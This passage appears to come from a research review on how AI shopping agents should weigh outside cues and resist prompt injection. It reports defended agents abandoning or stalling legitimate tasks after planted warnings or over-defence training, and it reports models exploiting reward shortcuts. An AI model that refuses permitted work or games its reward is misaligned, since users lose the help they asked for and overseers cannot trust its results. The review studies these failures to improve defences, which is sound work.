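With 60 tasks, a difference of a few points means little, but a fall from 53% to 0% is meaningful. Such a fall may not show up on other benchmarks, because their tasks seldom depend on outside instructions. For example, the defence in *PIPETTE* (2026) lowered one model's success rate on AgentDojo only from 93.8% to 92.8%.

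In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) placed a necessary hint and an irrelevant instruction side by side in files an agent would naturally read. A defence called SIC reduced how often GPT-5.4 mini carried out the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%, but it also deleted the hint, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%. An agent can be selective, though. With no added defence, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of the irrelevant instructions and completed 77% of the tasks in which it had seen the hint (counting only those it could do with full instructions). GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks but resisted only 27% of the instructions.

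### Does disobedience turn into disbelief?

An agent that has learned not to follow instructions on web pages might also stop believing the information on them. No study settles whether this happens, and the evidence is mixed.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that some defended models still used outside text as information but became reluctant to act on it. In one task, the undefended model used its tools to retrieve a verification code and completed a password change. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish the job alone. On the AgentDyn tasks with no attack, a defence called SecAlign++ reduced a Gemma model's success rate from 61.7% to 45.6%. The defended models seem to have believed the outside text even when they didn't act on it, but this interpretation rests on examples of behaviour. The study didn't measure how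 strongly the models believed what they read.

Hermon and colleagues got less reassuring results when they planted questions in text to test whether a model would obey them, treat them as ordinary content or ignore them. For instance, if the task was to list every university in a document, the planted question might be "Which state is Stanford in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the question, and one that adds Stanford to the list has treated it as content. In 252 agent tasks, an undefended Llama model obeyed the planted text or treated it as content 44% of the time, and the version trained with SecAlign did so only 32% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed it but ignored it in almost half the tasks. However, the planted text was phrased as a question or command, so these models may treat a plain statement such as "4.5 stars" differently.

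*TRACER* (2026) trains a model on false answers labelled "verified" as well as planted instructions, so the training partly targets what the model believes. Successful attacks fell from 65.5% to 6.1% on familiar wording. That drop alone doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise false answers or to discount every answer it was given.

Telling an agent to be cautious in general can make it more likely to trust outsiders who tell it to stop. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, in documents that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. When Xiao told Gemini 3 Flash to put restraint first, the share of tasks it would normally complete but abandoned because of the warning rose from 9.8% to 86.3%. In a smaller set of 15 tasks, telling agents to check warnings against official records, and labelling how trustworthy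 each source was, raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% to 100% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after defence training. Researchers could show it plain statements from sources of known accuracy and measure how far each statement shifts the model's log-odds. These shifts would stay the same if the training taught only disobedience, but would shrink for good and bad sources alike if it taught disbelief.

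### Where a fixed rule is still better

When a mistake could be ruinous, an agent should refuse to act on an outside recommendation rather than judge each case. If acting is justified only when the chance that a page is hostile is below 0.1%, the agent would have to tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance, and no agent can. So it shouldn't send passwords or identity numbers to an address that only a web page recommends, or turn off a firewall because a forum post says so. A fixed rule also suits questions of permission, such as whether to add a paid extra, because evidence about the extra can't settle whether the agent is allowed to buy it.

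Rules can also work well when they depend on something the system already records. Louck and colleagues propose letting sellers describe their own products but not their rivals'. A catalogue records who wrote each entry, so a program can apply this rule without working out who is right. When the rule was used to decide which listings to act on, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't catch sellers who lie about their own products. Applied strictly, it would also remove a maker's admission that a rival's cartridges work just as well, which is some of the best evidence a seller can give.

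Ignoring a cue can be better than badly overrating it. Suppose an agent will pay $20 extra for a badge worth only $6. It loses $14 each time it buys a badged printer at that premium, while an agent that ignores badges loses $3 each time the prices are equal. If those are the only two situations, the agent that ignores badges does better once the premium appears in more than about 18% of purchases. If a model can't tell good sources from bad ones, its developer may be right to have it ignore all outside recommendations until a better model is available.

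## Training agents to trust sources as much as they deserve

A model trained to ignore all outside advice has to learn only one response, but to weigh advice, it needs examples of both good and bad advice and some way to tell them apart. Researchers have tried using the model's own knowledge to tell them apart, and later the source's past answers. Others have rewarded models for accurately stating how sure they are.

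### Learning when to be persuaded

Most early research on persuading language models looked at how easily someone could talk them into mistakes. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also tested whether training a model to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting corrections.

The researchers had two small models argue about trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models generated several alternative replies, some from prompts to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others from prompts to be receptive or stubborn. This produced a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point if its own answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the replies that branched from it.

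The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. They trained some models only on pairs in which the better reply resisted, some only on pairs in which it gave way, and some on equal numbers of both. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer after this training.

| Training | Other speaker wrong | Other speaker right | Overall |
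|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training only to resist left the model almost unable to accept a correction. It didn't help the model defend right answers either, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. In the smaller Mistral-7B, the same training raised the score for defending right answers from 25% to 65%, but lowered the score for accepting corrections from 66% to 22%.

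Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that a model with balanced training switched answers when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own, and that the other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. Comparing probabilities works for trivia, where the model often has some knowledge of the answer. But an agent with no knowledge of either printer has nothing to compare the seller's claim with.

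### The model's memory against a document

A similar problem arises when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested each question twice, once with a document supporting the right answer and once with a document supporting a wrong one.

To create their training data, they had Llama-3-8B argue both for and against a document. If the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document and asked it to explain why the document was right. Then they told it, falsely, that the document was wrong and asked it to explain why. If the model's own answer was right, they did the reverse with an incorrect document. The training taught the model to prefer the true explanation.

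Training raised accuracy from 53.5% to 62.4% over the same reasoning method without training, averaged across true and false documents and six sets of questions. Without training, a simple rule that kept the model's own answer whenever it was confident enough reached 58.7%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained up to 24 points when prompted to weigh its own knowledge against the document.

On one set of trivia questions, the training made the model more accurate with false documents but less accurate with true ones. The untrained model, when simply given a document and told to use it, was right 96% of the time with true documents and 12% with false ones. The trained model scored 85% and 61%, so it does better overall only if more than about 18% of documents are false. Half of the documents in the test were false, which is far more than an agent would find in, say, a collection of printer manuals.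 A model trained on so many false documents may also treat documents as likely to be false in every setting.

### Building a profile of each source

Neither method gives the model any information about who is speaking. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of what each speaker has said before. The model sees a question, the answers of several other models (its peers), and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. It isn't told which of the earlier answers were right, so it has to work that out.

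The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final answer. During training, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. Accuracy improved, but it could have done so even if the model ignored the peers' records, so the researchers changed the peers' behaviour after training. In one test the peers swapped roles, so the one with the perfect record was now wrong. In another, both were wrong. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on a set of maths problems.

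| Test | Peers give only answers | Peers show their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual roles | 73% | 86% |
| Roles swapped | 62% | 81% |
| Both peers wrong | 5% | 49% |

A model that relied on the peers' track records would have followed the wrong peer when the roles were swapped, and should have done very badly. This one lost only 5 to 11 points, so it was mostly judging the current answers. When both peers were wrong and gave only answers, it was right 5% of the time, although the same model trained to work alone solved 65% of the problems. It had apparently learned to pick one of the peers' answers, which the training would have encouraged because one of them was always correct in training.

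Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages.

1. The model sees only the record. It writes a profile of the peers and names the most trustworthy one.
2. The model sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the record. It then answers the question.

The model gets a reward of 1 in the first stage if it names the reliable peer, and a separate reward in the second stage if its answer is right. With both rewards, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 73% to 81% when peers gave only answers, and from 86% to 100% when they showed their reasoning. Without the reward for naming the reliable peer, the two-stage setup reached 76% and 95% respectively.

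The stages had to be kept separate. When Zhou and colleagues added the naming reward to the ordinary one-stage method, accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. The model had access to the new answers while selecting which peer to trust, and it used them to predict which peer would earn the reward.

The researchers then tried larger models with four peers, three of which gave wrong answers backed by plausible reasoning. The trained Qwen 3-4B answered 90% of 90 general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 81% for a model almost eight times its size that had no record to use. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 88% to 99% with the two-stage prompts and no training. When the peers were ordinary models of varying ability, the gains were smaller, and accuracy sometimes fell.

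Swapping the roles now hurt accuracy, as it should if the models were using the record. With the naming prompt and answers only, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 98% to 67%. But the profiles also made it more vulnerable to wrong peers. On 40 hard science questions, when every peer was wrong, it was right 35% of the time with the profile and 72% without it. Having it work out its own answer before considering the peers raised the 35% to 55%. It scored 90% when it worked alone.

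A likely reason for this excessive trust is that the profile contains a name but no number. It describes a peer that has been right five times out of five the same way as one that has only done better than the others. Even five right answers out of five justify an estimated accuracy of only about 67%, by the counting method used earlier for a review site choosing among four printers. A single name also doesn't show what a peer is good at, and Guan notes that overall ratings miss how credibility depends on the claim. A more useful profile for a shop would be "badge went to the better printer in 14 of 20 cases, delivery dates right in 19 of 20".

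### When the label becomes the answer

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label such as "high" or "low" to each piece of evidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models use these labels by swapping high and low while leaving the evidence unchanged. They think the label should affect how confident the model is and whether it looks for more evidence, but that the verdict should depend on what the evidence says.

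Confidence and searching nearly always moved in the intended direction, but the verdicts often changed too. Reinforcement learning made this worse in Qwen3-8B, the larger of two models. A swap changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts before training and 15% afterwards, while accuracy fell slightly. The reward did not depend directly on the labels, but every training claim with evidence from a low-trust source was marked false, so a model could earn reward just by reading the label.

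Su and colleagues then trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. This reduced changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the improvement carried over to a test with the labels removed. The training had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Applying this remedy to shopping would be a mistake. If a developer moved the "most popular" badge from one printer to another but kept the same printer as the right answer, the agent would learn to give badges no weight. Su and colleagues' rule makes sense when the evidence is enough to answer the question without the label. On a product page, the badge is part of the evidence, so moving it should sometimes change the best choice.

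### Rewarding honest confidence

To give a badge the right weight, an agent needs a probability, and ordinary rewards don't teach one. A model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gains nothing by admitting that it guessed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had a model state its confidence with each answer and rewarded it by

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

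where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer given with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong one earns −1. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

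The squared term is the Brier score, one of a family of "proper scoring rules" that people can't improve by misstating their beliefs. The logarithmic score also belongs to this family, but its penalty has no upper limit and it wouldn't work here. Suppose an agent is asked which of two similar printers is better. If it picked one and honestly reported 50% confidence, its reward would average about −0.19. It could get 0, a higher reward, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

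Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the right level of confidence depended on how much evidence was left. Accuracy was 62%, about the same as with the ordinary reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. The improvement carried over only partly to six other kinds of question that the model hadn't trained on, where the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary reward and 40 for the original model. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

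### Copying an ideal reasoner

When a task's rules are simple enough, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly, and a language model can learn from its answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way using a flight-booking game in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

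The researchers wrote a program that considers all 624 possible sets of preferences and updates their probabilities after each round. They trained three language models to imitate its recommendations. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on the flights the users actually wanted. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | No training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's answers |
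|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program was right 81% of the time, but only 58% after the first round. Its answers were still better training data than correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because imitating a careful guess might teach a model to stay uncertain and keep updating. The correct flight in an early round often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn to derive it from what it has seen.

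The skill also transferred to other tasks. Training Gemma only on flights raised its accuracy at recommending hotels from 37% to 66%, and its accuracy in a simulated online shop with real products from 54% to 73%. Training directly on shopping gave even better results.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of these models in a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They found that the Gemma model trained on the program's answers agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When the model trained on the program's answers disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice.

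The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. The estimates were more accurate in the model trained on the program's answers, which also used them better. Transplanting its estimates into the other model improved that model's performance, but not to the same level. This is encouraging for source reliability, because models in the Learn2Discern experiments both misjudged news sites and barely used the judgements they had.

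These models learned about users, though, rather than sources. The arithmetic is the same for both, since a user's choice and a shop's badge are each a clue to something hidden. It is an open question whether a model trained on one would get better at the other.

### A proposal: simulated shops

The rest of this section sets out a proposal that combines these methods for badges and defaults. None of the researchers above tested it.

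A developer would generate thousands of simulated shops. Each has hidden settings, such as how often its badge goes to the better product, what share of its reviews are bought, how much it earns on each item, and whether it sets defaults to suit customers or to make money. Each simulated user also has hidden habits and tastes. Because the developer chose these settings, a program can calculate how much each cue is worth in each shop.

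The agent must be able to find clues to the hidden settings, or the best it could do would be to treat every shop as average. One shop might publish how it awards its badge. For another, the agent might see 20 earlier badges with laboratory results for the same products. A purchase would then go as follows:

1. The agent sees the clues about the shop, but not the products, and writes a profile with an estimated accuracy for each cue.
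2. It sees the product page and its user's request, and states the probability that each product is the better one for this user.
3. It buys something, pays for more evidence, or asks the user a question.
4. The simulation works out how well the purchase suits the user and subtracts the price and the cost of any checks.

Training could begin by having the agent imitate the program's answers, as in the flight game, and continue with rewards. The first step uses the separation from Epistemic Context Learning but replaces the name with numbers. It also resembles the Learn2Discern prompt that had models rate a source first, which helped even without training.

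Rewarding an agent only for the user's outcome would teach it to accept an ink subscription that nobody asked for whenever the subscription saved money. The simulation should therefore also penalise the agent for accepting any paid extra that the user hasn't authorised, even a bargain, and reward it for mentioning a good one. Some pages should contain planted instructions, so that the agent learns to believe the useful facts on a page without following the instructions there.

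### One reward, worked through

Suppose printer A has a badge and costs $10 more than printer B, and the better printer is worth $30 more to the user. Buying A instead of B leaves the user $20 better off if A is the better printer and $40 worse off if B is.

The badge goes to the better printer 60% of the time in shop 1 and 90% in shop 2. Buying A loses $4 on average in shop 1 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40) and gains $14 in shop 2, so the agent should buy B in shop 1 and A in shop 2.

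Let the reward in dollars be

$$\text{reward} = \text{gain over buying B} - 30\,(q - b)^2$$

where *q* is the agent's stated probability that A is better, and *b* is 1 if A really is better and 0 if not. In shop 1, an agent that says 60% and buys B gains nothing from the purchase. It loses $4.80 for its forecast if A turns out to be better and $10.80 if B does, which averages $7.20. The table compares this agent with two cruder ones.

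| Agent | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% and buys A in both shops | −13.90 | 11.30 | −1.30 |
| Says 50% and buys B in both shops | −7.50 | −7.50 | −7.50 |
| Says 60% and buys B, then says 90% and buys A | −7.20 | 11.30 | 2.05 |

The agent that weighs the badge earns the most, but which of the other two comes second depends on the mix of shops. If fewer than about a quarter of the shops were like shop 2, ignoring badges would earn more than always trusting them. A model that hasn't yet learned to tell shops apart will drift towards whichever habit earns more, and it may get stuck there. A developer who filled the simulation with dishonest shops would probably end up with an agent that has the kind of over-defence that already affects guard models.

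Varying the price can serve much of the same purpose as asking the agent for a forecast. If A's extra cost varies evenly between $0 and $30, an agent that treats a 60% badge as a 90% one overpays by an average of $5.40 per purchase. In general, the average loss is $60 times the square of the error in the agent's probability, so purchase outcomes penalize that error as a Brier score would. This helps because an agent could learn to state sensible probabilities and then ignore them when it buys.

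### Shortcuts

A model will use anything in the simulation that predicts the reward. If all the honest shops wrote "Overall Pick" and all the dishonest ones wrote "Hot Deal", the agent would learn the phrases and ignore the shops' records. Su and colleagues' training data has this flaw because low-trust labels appear only with false claims. The developer should therefore assign wording, page layout and brand names at random, regardless of how informative the cue is.

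The simulation also needs cases in which every cue is wrong and cases in which the best choice is to buy nothing. Otherwise, the agent could learn to copy, as the model with two peers did. Some badges should do worse than chance, such as those given to overstocked, unpopular products. Models don't seem to correct for such sources. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt put its accuracy at 0%. Rewarding agreement with a cue, as the same researchers did with their very small transformer, would make this worse.

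Testing the agent on shops held out of training would show whether it had learned to weigh cues or had only memorised the simulation. Changing only the shop names would make the test too easy. The developer should hold back whole kinds of cue, for example by training on badges and ratings and testing on pre-ticked boxes, as well as some of the reasons a shop might mislead. The earlier results suggest that the agent will do worse in unfamiliar shops but still better than a model without this training.

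Testers should also report results for each kind of shop separately. Across the two shops above, the badged printer is better in 75% of all cases. An agent that gave it a 75% chance of being better in each shop would therefore look perfectly calibrated in the pooled results, even though it had learned nothing about either shop.

A simulation contains only the tricks and habits its developer thought of, so the last test should use real products. Researchers could show the agent real star ratings for pairs of products that a laboratory has tested. An agent that weighs the ratings well should usually have only modest confidence in the higher-rated product, since star ratings match laboratory results poorly.

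### Sources that change

A source's track record is useful only while the source keeps behaving as it did. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may rely too heavily on a peer that was reliable in the past but has since failed or been compromised. A shop could become unreliable on purpose, by awarding a badge honestly for two years and then selling it to the highest bidder.

An agent can guard against this by giving old cases less weight. Suppose a badge was right 70 times out of 100, with the errors evenly spread, and then only 3 times in the next 10. If the agent counts all cases equally and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it still estimates the badge's accuracy at 66%. If each old case loses a tenth of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the estimate drops to 45%. But even a very long record then never counts for more than ten cases, so the agent can't become very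 sure of a source that is stable. In the simulation, some shops should change suddenly, some slowly and most not at all, so that the agent learns how quickly to discount old cases.

Sellers will also adapt to the trained agent. A developer could add seller agents like those of Tang and colleagues to the simulation, reward them for sales, and keep training the shopping agent against the tactics they develop. This would be expensive, and real sellers may still find new tactics.

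The agent would be somewhat protected if it formed its own view from the specifications before looking at any cues, as Gemini was when all its peers were wrong. For example, an agent that has already calculated the cost of ink has a reason to object when a formerly reliable site recommends the most expensive printer.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The developer can tell which printer suits a simulated user because the developer chose that user's preferences, but there is no such list for real users. In Qiu and colleagues' test with 500 people, participants stated their preferences and then chose flights that didn't always match them. Every method was less accurate with these people than with simulated users, though the trained language models did better than the program they had learned from.

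Simulated users may also be too alike. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. If a language model invents the simulated users, it may make them all want the cheapest option, and the agent would then learn to treat a low price as proof of a good choice.

Customer feedback is an imperfect substitute because it doesn't cover the printers people didn't buy. People may also be happier with a printer because the agent told them it was the most popular one, so an agent rewarded for satisfaction on the day of purchase could learn to repeat flattering badges. Satisfaction six months later, or the number of returns and cancelled subscriptions, would be harder to influence in this way, but these results would arrive slowly and give little indication of which cue was at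 fault.

Developers may do better to leave taste out of the training on sources. Someone can measure whether a cartridge prints 200 pages, how often a printer jams and what it costs to run, so a developer can reward an agent for trusting the right source on these questions. For matters of taste, such as how much a user minds noise, the developer can vary the answer at random in the simulation and reward the agent for asking.
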